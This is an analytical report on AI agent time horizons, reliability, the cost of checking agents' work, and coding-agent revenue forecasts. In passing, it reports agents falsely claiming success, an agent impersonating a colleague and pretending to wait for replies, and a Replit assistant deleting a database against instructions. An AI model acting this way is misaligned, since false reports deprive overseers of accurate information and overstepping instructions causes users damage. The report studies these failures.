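Critics objected early on to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only six tasks between two and four hours long in the original set, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and warned that a lab could lengthen its horizon by training on such contests. METR has since increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

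In January, one of the method's main authors agreed that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem, but still defended the trend (METR, 2026). The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors in individual task times hardly change the slope.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks lasting 16 hours to five days. It also criticized METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, the labs' own coding agents, even though these had improved what models could do in practice. METR's current description of its method lists both among the setups it can choose from when preparing an evaluation.

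Others dispute the shape of the curve METR fits to each agent's success rate across task lengths, which has only two parameters. Because of this, a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short ones. A METR researcher conceded that a more flexible curve would be better, but said that there were too few tasks to fit one reliably and that METR wanted a method people could easily understand. In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, lowering some by up to 20%. It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to modeling choices.

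Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, fitted a more flexible curve by giving all the models the same shape. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's curve did. It also showed that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch beyond the longest existing tasks, a range that any forecast for 2028 has to cover.

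The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this could make tasks look shorter than they are and so understate what AI can do. METR's author replied that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently off by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

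The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's horizon. The four-month doubling time is probably less certain than the seven-month one, because it depends more on long tasks that nobody has timed. A METR researcher relayed a colleague's concern that, if METR has consistently misjudged the length of those tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

### When agents would reach the thresholds

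The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the current length. A working month is 167 hours, or 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours, so reaching it takes 3.4 doublings. At 80% success, the best public figure for early 2026 was 1.5 hours, according to METR's Frontier Risk Report. The table's fast rate uses the doubling time since 2023, and its slow rate uses a doubling time of seven months.

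| Threshold | Starting point | Doublings needed | Fast rate | Slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 16 hours, April 2026 | 3.4 | 15 months (summer 2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| Three working days, 80% success | 1.5 hours, early 2026 | 4.0 | 17 months (mid-2027) | 28 months (mid-2028) |
| One working week, 80% success | 1.5 hours, early 2026 | 4.7 | 20 months (autumn 2027) | 33 months (late 2028) |

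METR originally projected that agents would reach a month-long horizon in 2030. Projected dates are now two to three years earlier, mostly because progress has since been faster than the long-run trend.

The second row shows the software milestone. Anthropic would reach it about mid-2027 at the fast rate and around the middle of 2028, its target year, at the slow rate. OpenAI has plenty of time before its 2030 target at either rate. For its 2027 target of $105 billion, it would have only half a year to sell the new ability even at the fast rate, so it will have to rely mostly on agents much like today's that year.

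Uncertainty about the starting points also widens the range of projected dates. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 55 hours, the top of METR's interval, the month-long threshold would come as early as November 2026. If it was 8.5 hours, the threshold would come in autumn 2028 at the slow rate.

It's also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. In one METR example, an agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's data can't be used to distinguish these cases because none of its tasks include that kind of feedback.

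### From METR's tasks to paid work

People often repost METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR interprets its results much more cautiously. Its tasks come with clear instructions, and its human testers have little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

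The tasks are also mostly about software. In a follow-up, METR found similar horizons for math, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Outside software, the time a task takes people may not be the right measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that it predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, OpenAI found no link between what a job paid and how often its models succeeded at it in SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs. A longer horizon may therefore not bring in proportionally more revenue.

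Many customers will also want a success rate above 50%, but METR can't measure horizons at 99%. That would take around 300 varied tasks at each length and almost no errors in the tasks.

Data from inside the labs suggest a large gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research work with estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons. On September 1, this conversion put the best models at 26.7 hours with 80% success, which would already meet the software milestone. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

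Part of that difference comes from comparing different models. When Naam compares the same models, the converted estimates are 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. The conversion may also be too generous. Starting from 1.5 hours in early 2026, even the fast rate gives less than 5 hours by September.

If 12 minutes is the right starting point, agents need 6.9 doublings to reach 24 hours at 80% success. That would take until spring 2029 at the fast rate and autumn 2030 at the slow one. Anthropic would miss its 2028 target unless it found the revenue elsewhere, and OpenAI might reach the milestone only near the end of its target year, 2030. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

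These dates are probably too pessimistic. Employees sometimes give agents tasks that no agent could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions are unclear, and even a few of these make 80% success hard to reach at any length. OpenAI's agents also improved quickly on longer tasks. The company reported in November that they finished an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. But that is a much lower success rate than the milestone requires, on tasks less than a fifth as long.

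## How reliable must an agent be before customers pay for unsupervised work?

If an unnoticed mistake on an eight-hour job costs $2,000, an agent has to succeed about 94% of the time before a customer saves money by not checking its work. If the mistake costs $20,000, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time. Customers can also profit from much less reliable agents, but they have to pay someone to check the work, which lowers what they will pay a lab.

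### When an agent is worth its price

Suppose a worker who costs w dollars an hour would take T hours to do a job by hand, for a total of w·T. If she gives it to an agent, she pays a price c and spends R hours checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability q. When it fails, she does the job herself, at a cost of w·T. On a share e of jobs she misses a mistake, which does damage L on top of the cost of redoing the work. The average cost of using the agent is then

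c + w·R + (1 − q)·w·T + e·L

The agent is worth using if this comes to less than w·T. Subtracting (1 − q)·w·T from both sides gives the break-even condition:

q·w·T > c + w·R + e·L

Suppose a job takes a worker 8 hours by hand at $75 an hour. Checking the agent's work takes her 1.5 hours, and in 2% of jobs she misses a mistake that costs $2,000. An agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of $300 in wages per job. Checking costs $112.50 and missed mistakes cost an average of $40, so the most the agent is worth paying for is $147.50 per job.

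| Success rate | Average wages saved | Highest price with 1.5 hours of checking | Highest price with 5 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $300 | $147.50 | None (the customer loses $115 even if the agent is free) |
| 80% | $480 | $327.50 | $65 |

Five hours of checking eliminates the gain at a 50% success rate and most of the gain at 80%. Just under six hours eliminates the rest.

Checking an eight-hour job may take longer than an hour and a half. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professional tasks, the work took people 404 minutes on average, and expert graders needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version. At that ratio, checking an eight-hour job takes 2.2 hours, and the highest prices fall to about $98 and $278. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time. If the professional redid the rest, using GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times faster.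 *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that even a model that never failed would have made it at most 3.6 times faster, because someone still has to read the output. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, which raises q but doesn't by itself reduce R.

### When checking stops paying

If nobody checks the agent's work, R is zero, but every failure goes unnoticed, so e rises to 1 − q. At 80% success, the expected loss is 20% of $2,000, or $400, and the highest price worth paying drops from $327.50 to $80.

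Checking is worthwhile as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose the checker catches nine failures in ten, which leaves the example's 2% uncaught when the agent succeeds 80% of the time. If q is the agent's success rate, checking prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × (1 − q) × $2,000 and costs $112.50. These amounts are equal when the agent fails 6.25% of the time, so the customer does better without checking above about 94% success. At 99%, the unsupervised job is worth up to $574, which is 75% more than a checked job at 80%. If a failure loses $20,000 instead of $2,000, the threshold rises to 99.4%.

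The 80% success milestone for coding therefore makes sense only if owners keep reviewing the code. The 95% threshold for operating ordinary software is close to the point where a firm could stop checking the agent's work, provided the agent's mistakes do fairly little damage.

A customer also has to measure the agent's success rate. In Lijo's example, checking a draft for errors takes five minutes on average and fixing an error takes ten, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time on average unless the error rate is below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the customer has to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. The same formula gives 47 jobs without a failure for a 6.25% failure rate and 478 for the $20,000 case. The customer would presumably have to start over with each new model.

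Customers who overestimate an agent's reliability can lose more than they save. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%.

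### How errors compound over a long job

Longer jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it finishes an N-step job with probability p^N. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of its 100-step jobs, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90%. To finish 80%, an agent can make only about one mistake in every 450 steps.

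*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to time. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In the break-even example, a two-day job at 25% success saves the same $300 in wages as a one-day job at 50%. But if the longer job takes twice as long to check, the highest price worth paying falls from $147.50 to $35. Under this model, a lab gains little by selling longer jobs until its agents fail less often per hour.

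Compounding a per-step error rate underestimates reliability when agents can fix their mistakes. An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and fixes the cause can still finish the job. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, a 1% error rate per step becomes 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR's time horizons also don't fit a constant failure rate very well. A 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the best figure for early 2026 was 1.5 hours. Agents probably fail some short jobs for reasons unrelated to the jobs' length.

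Older systems seem to have recovered poorly from errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover.

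Early mistakes also make the finished work harder to check. Later steps reuse a wrong table or a bad assumption as if it were correct, according to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), so the result can be internally consistent but wrong. A reviewer who reads only the final document will probably miss the error.

### Why checkable work comes first

If a machine can check the work, R and e both fall close to zero, and a failed attempt costs only the computing it used. Suppose an agent succeeds at an eight-hour job one time in five and charges $20 per attempt. With a free automatic check, a finished job costs $100 on average. If a person has to spend 1.5 hours checking each attempt, a finished job costs $662.50, more than the $600 it costs to do by hand. These averages assume that each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of success, which isn't true of jobs that the agent always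 fails.

An agent can be less reliable if a computer can check its work, and mathematics is the clearest case. In the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. If they had got each theorem right 99.9% of the time with no way to detect mistakes, the chance of a flawless result would have been less than one in a trillion. Because Lean detected failed proofs, the agents could try again. Anthropic says people occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

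In October, the company Axiom Math also formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to about 15,000 pages. Its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The work also revealed 34 notable places where the published proof needed changes, problems that expert readers had missed for decades.

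Automatic checking wasn't enough on its own. In the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that maps which theorems depend on which and splits the work into small pieces. The checker can also be faulty. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security firm Trail of Bits found in the proof checker Lean, since fixed, that made it accept a bogus short proof of the same theorem.

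Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Automatic tests catch many software faults but not all, and accounts have to balance, but no program can confirm that a legal memo gives good advice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of automating work will keep falling while the cost of verifying it rises, because experts are scarce and feedback on long jobs is slow. Firms would then be tempted to use work that nobody has checked. Labs could sell more for a while, but customers would be taking on losses they hadn't measured.

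### How consistent are agents?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks: GAIA, which requires web research and working with files, and τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. They didn't test the agents against attackers trying to hijack them.

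Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Results also varied from run to run. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

This finding is less discouraging for revenue than it sounds, because an agent's consistency score can fall as the agent improves. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. A better model that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, even though it is much more useful. Customers care more about how many jobs an agent gets right every time.

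*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses five public runs by each of five agents on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands into a computer.

| Agent | Tasks passed on the first run | Of those, passed on every run | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 | 70% |
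| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 22 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 34 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 22 | 51% |

On this test, reliability rose faster than the average score. Between the two OpenAI models, first-run passes nearly doubled and dependable passes more than tripled. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, first-run passes rose 38% and dependable passes 55%. But Fable 5.1 lost almost half its passes when it repeated the tasks, and on Agents' Last Exam, a second test of professional work, Opus 5.5's results varied more than Opus 5's. The public runs also used different settings, so small differences between agents mean little. Reliability probably improves with ability, though unevenly, and a single-run score still overstates what a customer can count on.

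### Can agents predict their own failures?

An agent that could flag its probable failures would save customers much of the checking. Suppose the 80% agent in the example flagged a quarter of its jobs, including nearly all its failures, and customers checked only those. If 2% of jobs still had a missed mistake, the highest price worth paying would rise from $327.50 to about $412.

Agents have been bad at predicting whether they will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the confidence of recent models matched their average success rate much better. But that isn't enough to decide which jobs to check, because an agent that reports 80% confidence on every job and succeeds on 80% of them gives no hint about which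 ones failed. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at separating their successes from their failures.

Agents can also make false claims about their finished work. Sediqin and colleagues regraded 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and confirmed that Opus 5 had falsely claimed success on 17 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55. A separate program may judge the work better than the agent itself. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), Salesforce researchers report that a simple model they trained on records of whole runs predicted failure better than existing methods on eight benchmarks.

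### Who pays when an agent fails

Some sellers now charge only when their AI succeeds. OpenAI lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, introduced plans in November that replace fees per user with charges for resolved issues. In a 2026 survey of companies building AI products, 23% used this kind of pricing, up from 18% six months earlier (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*).

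Under this arrangement, the seller bears the cost of failures that the customer notices. In the example at 80% success, a customer could pay up to $409 per successful job instead of $327.50 per attempt, and the seller's average income per attempt would be the same. Sellers can lose money this way at first. Rike and Buchanan report that the software company Intercom charged $0.99 for each support request its Fin agent resolved when it expected each one to cost $1.21, though Fin later became profitable.

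The customer and the seller also have to agree on what counts as success. *Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) reports that Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot each define a billable result differently. Zendesk evaluates each outcome itself, according to AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026). A customer that wants an independent count again has to pay for checking.

Paying per result doesn't cover mistakes that nobody notices until later. A refund returns the price c, but the loss L can be far larger. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. They also cite an American Bar Association article on a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell people.

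A guarantee or insurance policy could move this risk away from the customer, but covering missed mistakes would still cost at least e·L per job, which is $40 in the example with checking and $400 at 80% success without it. The insurer would also need a good estimate of e, which is much easier to get from a million short support requests than from a few hundred long projects. Guarantees will therefore probably reach low-priced, repetitive work first. At $0.99 per resolved request, a seller needs about a billion of them to earn $1 billion.

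## How good must software agents become for coding revenue to keep growing?

Coding agents probably earn OpenAI and Anthropic about $30 billion a year together. Agents that finish a few hours of work for an engineer to review could raise that considerably. To supply a large part of the revenue targeted for 2028 and 2030, agents would probably have to complete projects that take days, or write dependable software for people who can't read code.

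### What coding agents earn now

Anthropic publicly released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. In February 2026, the product's run rate was about $2.5 billion, or 18% of the $14 billion Anthropic reported for the whole company. That run rate had doubled since January 1, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. Among rival products, Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* puts Cursor, a code editor that runs on several labs' models, at $2 billion, and OpenAI's agent, Codex, at $1 billion in January.

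The later figures are estimates by TickerTrends, a data firm, which the Chinese business site Huxiu reports in 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

| Product | Date in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February | $2.5 billion | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | End of April | Over $10 billion | TickerTrends estimate |
| Claude Code | July 27 | $14.4 billion | TickerTrends estimate |
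| Claude Code | August 10 | $15.1 billion | TickerTrends estimate |
| Codex | January | $1 billion | Sacra |
| Codex | August 10 | $8.8 billion | TickerTrends estimate |

The Codex estimate is the weakest number in the table. TickerTrends first estimates OpenAI's revenue from businesses and then assumes that Codex earns 45% of it. The 21% growth it reports for Codex over four weeks is therefore just its estimate of how fast OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew.

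Claude Code's revenue grew more than fivefold between February and June, then hardly moved in July. Anthropic's overall growth has since picked up. Its run rate rose from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). October alone accounted for $10 billion of that increase (钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026)). That is 14% growth in a month, about what Anthropic's 2028 target requires each quarter, although a few weeks of heavy use can make a run rate jump.

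If Claude Code still supplies 22% of Anthropic's run rate, as it did in July, its own run rate is now about $18 billion. Codex's was roughly $6 billion in early July by TickerTrends' method, and OpenAI's business revenue more than doubled during the third quarter (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). If Codex kept its share of that revenue, its run rate is about $12 billion. That is about 17% of OpenAI's late-September run rate if Mills's figure of almost $70 billion is right, or 24% if the $50 billion in later reports is.

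Coding's full share is larger, because Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding tools also pay the labs for their models. VentureBeat calls Anthropic's growth "a single-product story", meaning Claude Code. 虎嗅网 disagrees, pointing out that Anthropic earns more by selling its models to businesses and other software makers. Both descriptions could fit, since many of those software makers sell coding tools. Anthropic splits its revenue by how customers pay, with $13.1 billion from metered use and $3.2 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026 (GeekPark's analysis of the prospectus), but this doesn't show how much of the metered use is code. The calculations below assume that coding brings in half of Anthropic's revenue, which is a reasonable guess.

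### What each developer would have to spend

If 30 million developers supplied all of Anthropic's 2028 revenue target of about $195 billion, each would have to spend $6,500 a year. That figure depends on who counts as a developer. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, estimated that there were about 20 million professional developers in 2025, which would raise the required spending to $9,750 each. The research firm SlashData counted about 47 million developers that year, including students and hobbyists, which would lower it to about $4,150 each.

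Claude Code and Codex together now bring in about $1,000 a year for each of the 30 million, so average spending would have to rise 6.5 times. Some people already spend far more. GeekPark reports that in the third quarter, the top 5% of Claude Enterprise users who had Claude Code spent about 20 times as much as users without it. Users without it spent just under $75 a month, so the top 5% were spending at a rate of close to $18,000 a year.

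OpenAI's own staff use much more than that. In *Research acceleration*, published in November, the company reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the list prices an outside customer would pay. At that rate, a researcher would use more than $6,500 by the end of the third day and about $550,000 over 230 working days. Some 350,000 people using AI at the same rate, about 1% of the world's developers, would supply the whole $195 billion.

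That figure is a poor guide to what customers will pay. OpenAI's researchers don't pay the list price, and OpenAI pays only for the computing. The company also has an unusual reason to spend heavily, since faster research could decide whether it stays ahead of Anthropic. The figure does show that one skilled person can find uses for an enormous amount of AI when someone else pays.

An agent that costs $6,500 a year is affordable for a well-paid engineer. If her time costs $75 an hour, the agent covers its price by saving her 87 hours a year, or just under two hours a week, after subtracting the time she spends checking its work. For a developer who costs an employer $15 an hour, it has to save 433 hours a year, or more than nine hours a week. Many of the 30 million developers work in countries where the cost is closer to $15 an hour, so an average of $6,500 would require engineers in rich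 countries to spend much more.

### Four levels of coding agent

How much a developer can usefully spend on agents depends on how much work she can hand over at once. The table separates four levels, with illustrative spending figures for each. The last column shows how many users at each level would bring in $100 billion, about half of Anthropic's target.

| Level | What the agent does | What limits spending | Spending per user per year | Users needed for $100 billion |
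|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Suggests code and answers questions while a developer works | The developer's hours at the keyboard | $500 | 200 million |
| Reviewed tasks | Finishes jobs of a few hours, which an engineer then checks | The engineer's time for reviewing | $5,000 | 20 million |
| Projects | Takes a job of several days from a written brief to code the owner accepts | The number of projects worth doing | $30,000 | 3.3 million |
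| Software for non-developers | Builds and maintains small programs for people who can't code | Trust in software that nobody has read | $900 | 111 million |

The project figure assumes 50 projects a year at $600 each, which is a third of the cost of three days of an engineer's time ($1,800 at $75 an hour). The figure for non-developers is the most that Claude Enterprise users without Claude Code now pay on average.

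There aren't enough developers for assistants to bring in $100 billion. In most heavy use today, an engineer reviews the agents' work, so her attention limits how much she can use them. Anthropic found in June that Claude Code users already averaged about 20 hours a week with it, according to 虎嗅网. If an engineer spends 900 hours a year, half her working time, reviewing agents' work, and each job takes 45 minutes to review, she can approve 1,200 jobs a year. At $10 a job, she spends $12,000. If the price falls by 40% and then by 40% again, as it did between Anthropic's last two Opus models, a job costs $3.60. She has no more hours for reviewing, so her spending falls to $4,320.

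Anthropic could come fairly close to its $100 billion target with reviewed tasks. PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, puts Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54%. If Anthropic won the same share of all 30 million developers, or about 16 million, and each spent $5,000, it would earn $81 billion. To reach $100 billion, about 760,000 of them would have to hand over whole projects and spend $30,000 each. But it is optimistic to expect 16 million developers to pay $5,000. If only half did, about 2.4 million, almost a third of those paying, would have to be handing over whole projects by 2028.

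To meet its 2027 target, OpenAI will have to rely on reviewed tasks, because project-level agents will probably arrive too late. It can't reach its 2030 target without one of the last two levels. In the strict case, OpenAI needs $265 billion from work that AI can't yet do reliably. If coding supplied half of that, it would take about 4.4 million developers at the project level, in addition to the ones Anthropic needs.

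People who aren't developers are a much larger market. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that Anthropic points investors to more than $40 trillion a year of value from knowledge work, of which half a percent would be $200 billion. He warns that this value is not the same as the revenue available to a company selling models. By June, about 20% of Codex's five million weekly users were analysts, marketers, bankers and other non-developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, writes code but hides it from users. Its early adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage, according to the prospectus passages that Rijo quotes.

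Users who can't read code pay little so far, and their agents need a higher success rate. A marketer who asks for a program to sort customer complaints can't check the code, so she needs an agent reliable enough to work unsupervised, which means a success rate of about 94% if an unnoticed mistake costs $2,000. But her programs are usually small, so agents may reach that rate on them before they reach 80% on a three-day engineering project.

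### Does the code hold up?

SWE-bench, the best-known coding test, gives an agent a real bug report and the project's code, then runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. Its standard version, SWE-bench Verified, is nearly useless now. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because it found that models had seen some of the answers in training and that faulty tests were rejecting correct fixes.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor that requires larger code changes, often across several files. When Scale AI released it in September 2025, the best models solved about 23% of its tasks. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to PitchBook. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the best score is probably higher now, and SWE-bench Pro may soon have the same problem as its predecessor.

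Automated tests are an incomplete measure of whether anyone would want a piece of code. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others were too poorly written to accept.

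The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes METR showed them, although the projects had already accepted those changes, and METR adjusted its results for this. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. METR tested older models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and today's models would probably do better. Even so, an agent's score can be much higher than the share of its fixes that maintainers would accept. If maintainers accepted half of the fixes behind a score of 69%, an agent would succeed about 35% of the time without further help, well short of the 80% in the software milestone.

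Code also has to keep working as it changes. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks drawn from the histories of real software projects, each covering 233 days and 71 updates on average. An agent has to extend a program over dozens of rounds without breaking what already works. Most of the models broke something in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, completed more than half of the tasks without breaking anything. A company that gives an agent a three-day project and then builds on the result for years would care more about whether the code keeps working than about any single fix.

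Earlier tools left similar problems in real projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters added code much faster for the first two months, and then the advantage faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and the code's complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. The projects adopted Cursor by early 2025, when it did much less on its own, so the result may not apply to today's agents. But writing code faster can leave a company with more to maintain.

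Anthropic is well placed to notice such problems early. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May, according to 虎嗅网, and 90% of Claude's own code by October, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). But writing most of the code is different from owning a project. Anthropic's engineers decide what to build, and they know the system well enough to judge Claude's work and reject what they don't like.

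### What OpenAI's researchers can hand over

OpenAI's November data cover work that people actually wanted done, so they are closer to a customer's experience than a benchmark is. On research tasks of two to four hours, the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Jobs of about that size belong to the level of reviewed tasks.

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. A training run produces a steady stream of numbers, and an agent can often tell from them whether something has gone wrong. Code that serves models has to be fast as well as correct, and it runs inside a large system that many other teams depend on. Much of the software that companies pay most for is probably more like this serving code.

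A rough projection puts the success rate at 80% around September 2027 if it keeps improving as it did from March to October. The odds of success rose from 0.30 (23 successes for every 77 failures) to 0.85 in those seven months, a factor of about 2.9. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, which would take about ten more months at that pace. If success on code for serving models improved equally fast from its lower start, it would reach 80% in early 2028.

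A forecast based on two measurements is weak, and the tasks may have changed between them. Researchers who trust an agent more will probably give it harder jobs, in which case the measured rate understates the improvement. They may also have learned which jobs not to give it, which would make the rate overstate the improvement. These dates apply only to jobs of two to four hours, while the software milestone requires the same success rate on 24-hour jobs.

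On this evidence, agents should be dependable at reviewed tasks for most kinds of software by 2028. Anthropic could sell a lot of that work before its target year ends. Agents are much less certain to be dependable on multi-day projects by then, and the maintenance results are a reason to expect delays.

### Will lower prices bring in more money?

Prices for coding agents are falling, partly because the labs are competing to sell to the same engineers. In July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, passed seven million weekly users. Within hours, Anthropic extended its promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. By late August, OpenAI's coding and office agents had 20 million weekly users, though nobody outside the company knows how many pay much.

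Cheaper open-weight models add to the pressure. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July, and it reportedly beat the American labs' best models on some benchmarks at a lower price. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, told staff that heavy Claude Code users get large bills and start looking for alternatives (赵, in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*). Taylor is a competitor, but Forrester's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, also reports that some organizations have pulled back because token costs got out of hand. 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) warns that unpredictable bills could send Codex customers to open-source tools too.

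Companies that cap spending per engineer limit coding revenue. At $200 a month each, 16 million developers would bring in $38 billion a year, about twice what Claude Code earns now. At $500, they would bring in $96 billion.

The opposing argument is that cheaper software will increase demand for it. Companies have long lists of programs they would like but can't afford, such as a tool for one small department or a replacement for an unpopular spreadsheet. If the cost of writing these programs fell by half, companies might order three times as many.

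Whether that raises a lab's revenue depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, known as the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of ε, a 40% price cut multiplies revenue by 0.6^(1 − ε). Revenue falls by 23% at an elasticity of 0.5, stays level at 1, and grows by 29% at 1.5. If price cuts of 40% a year alone drove sales, Anthropic would need an elasticity of about 2.1 to grow by 75% a year, as its path to 2028 requires.

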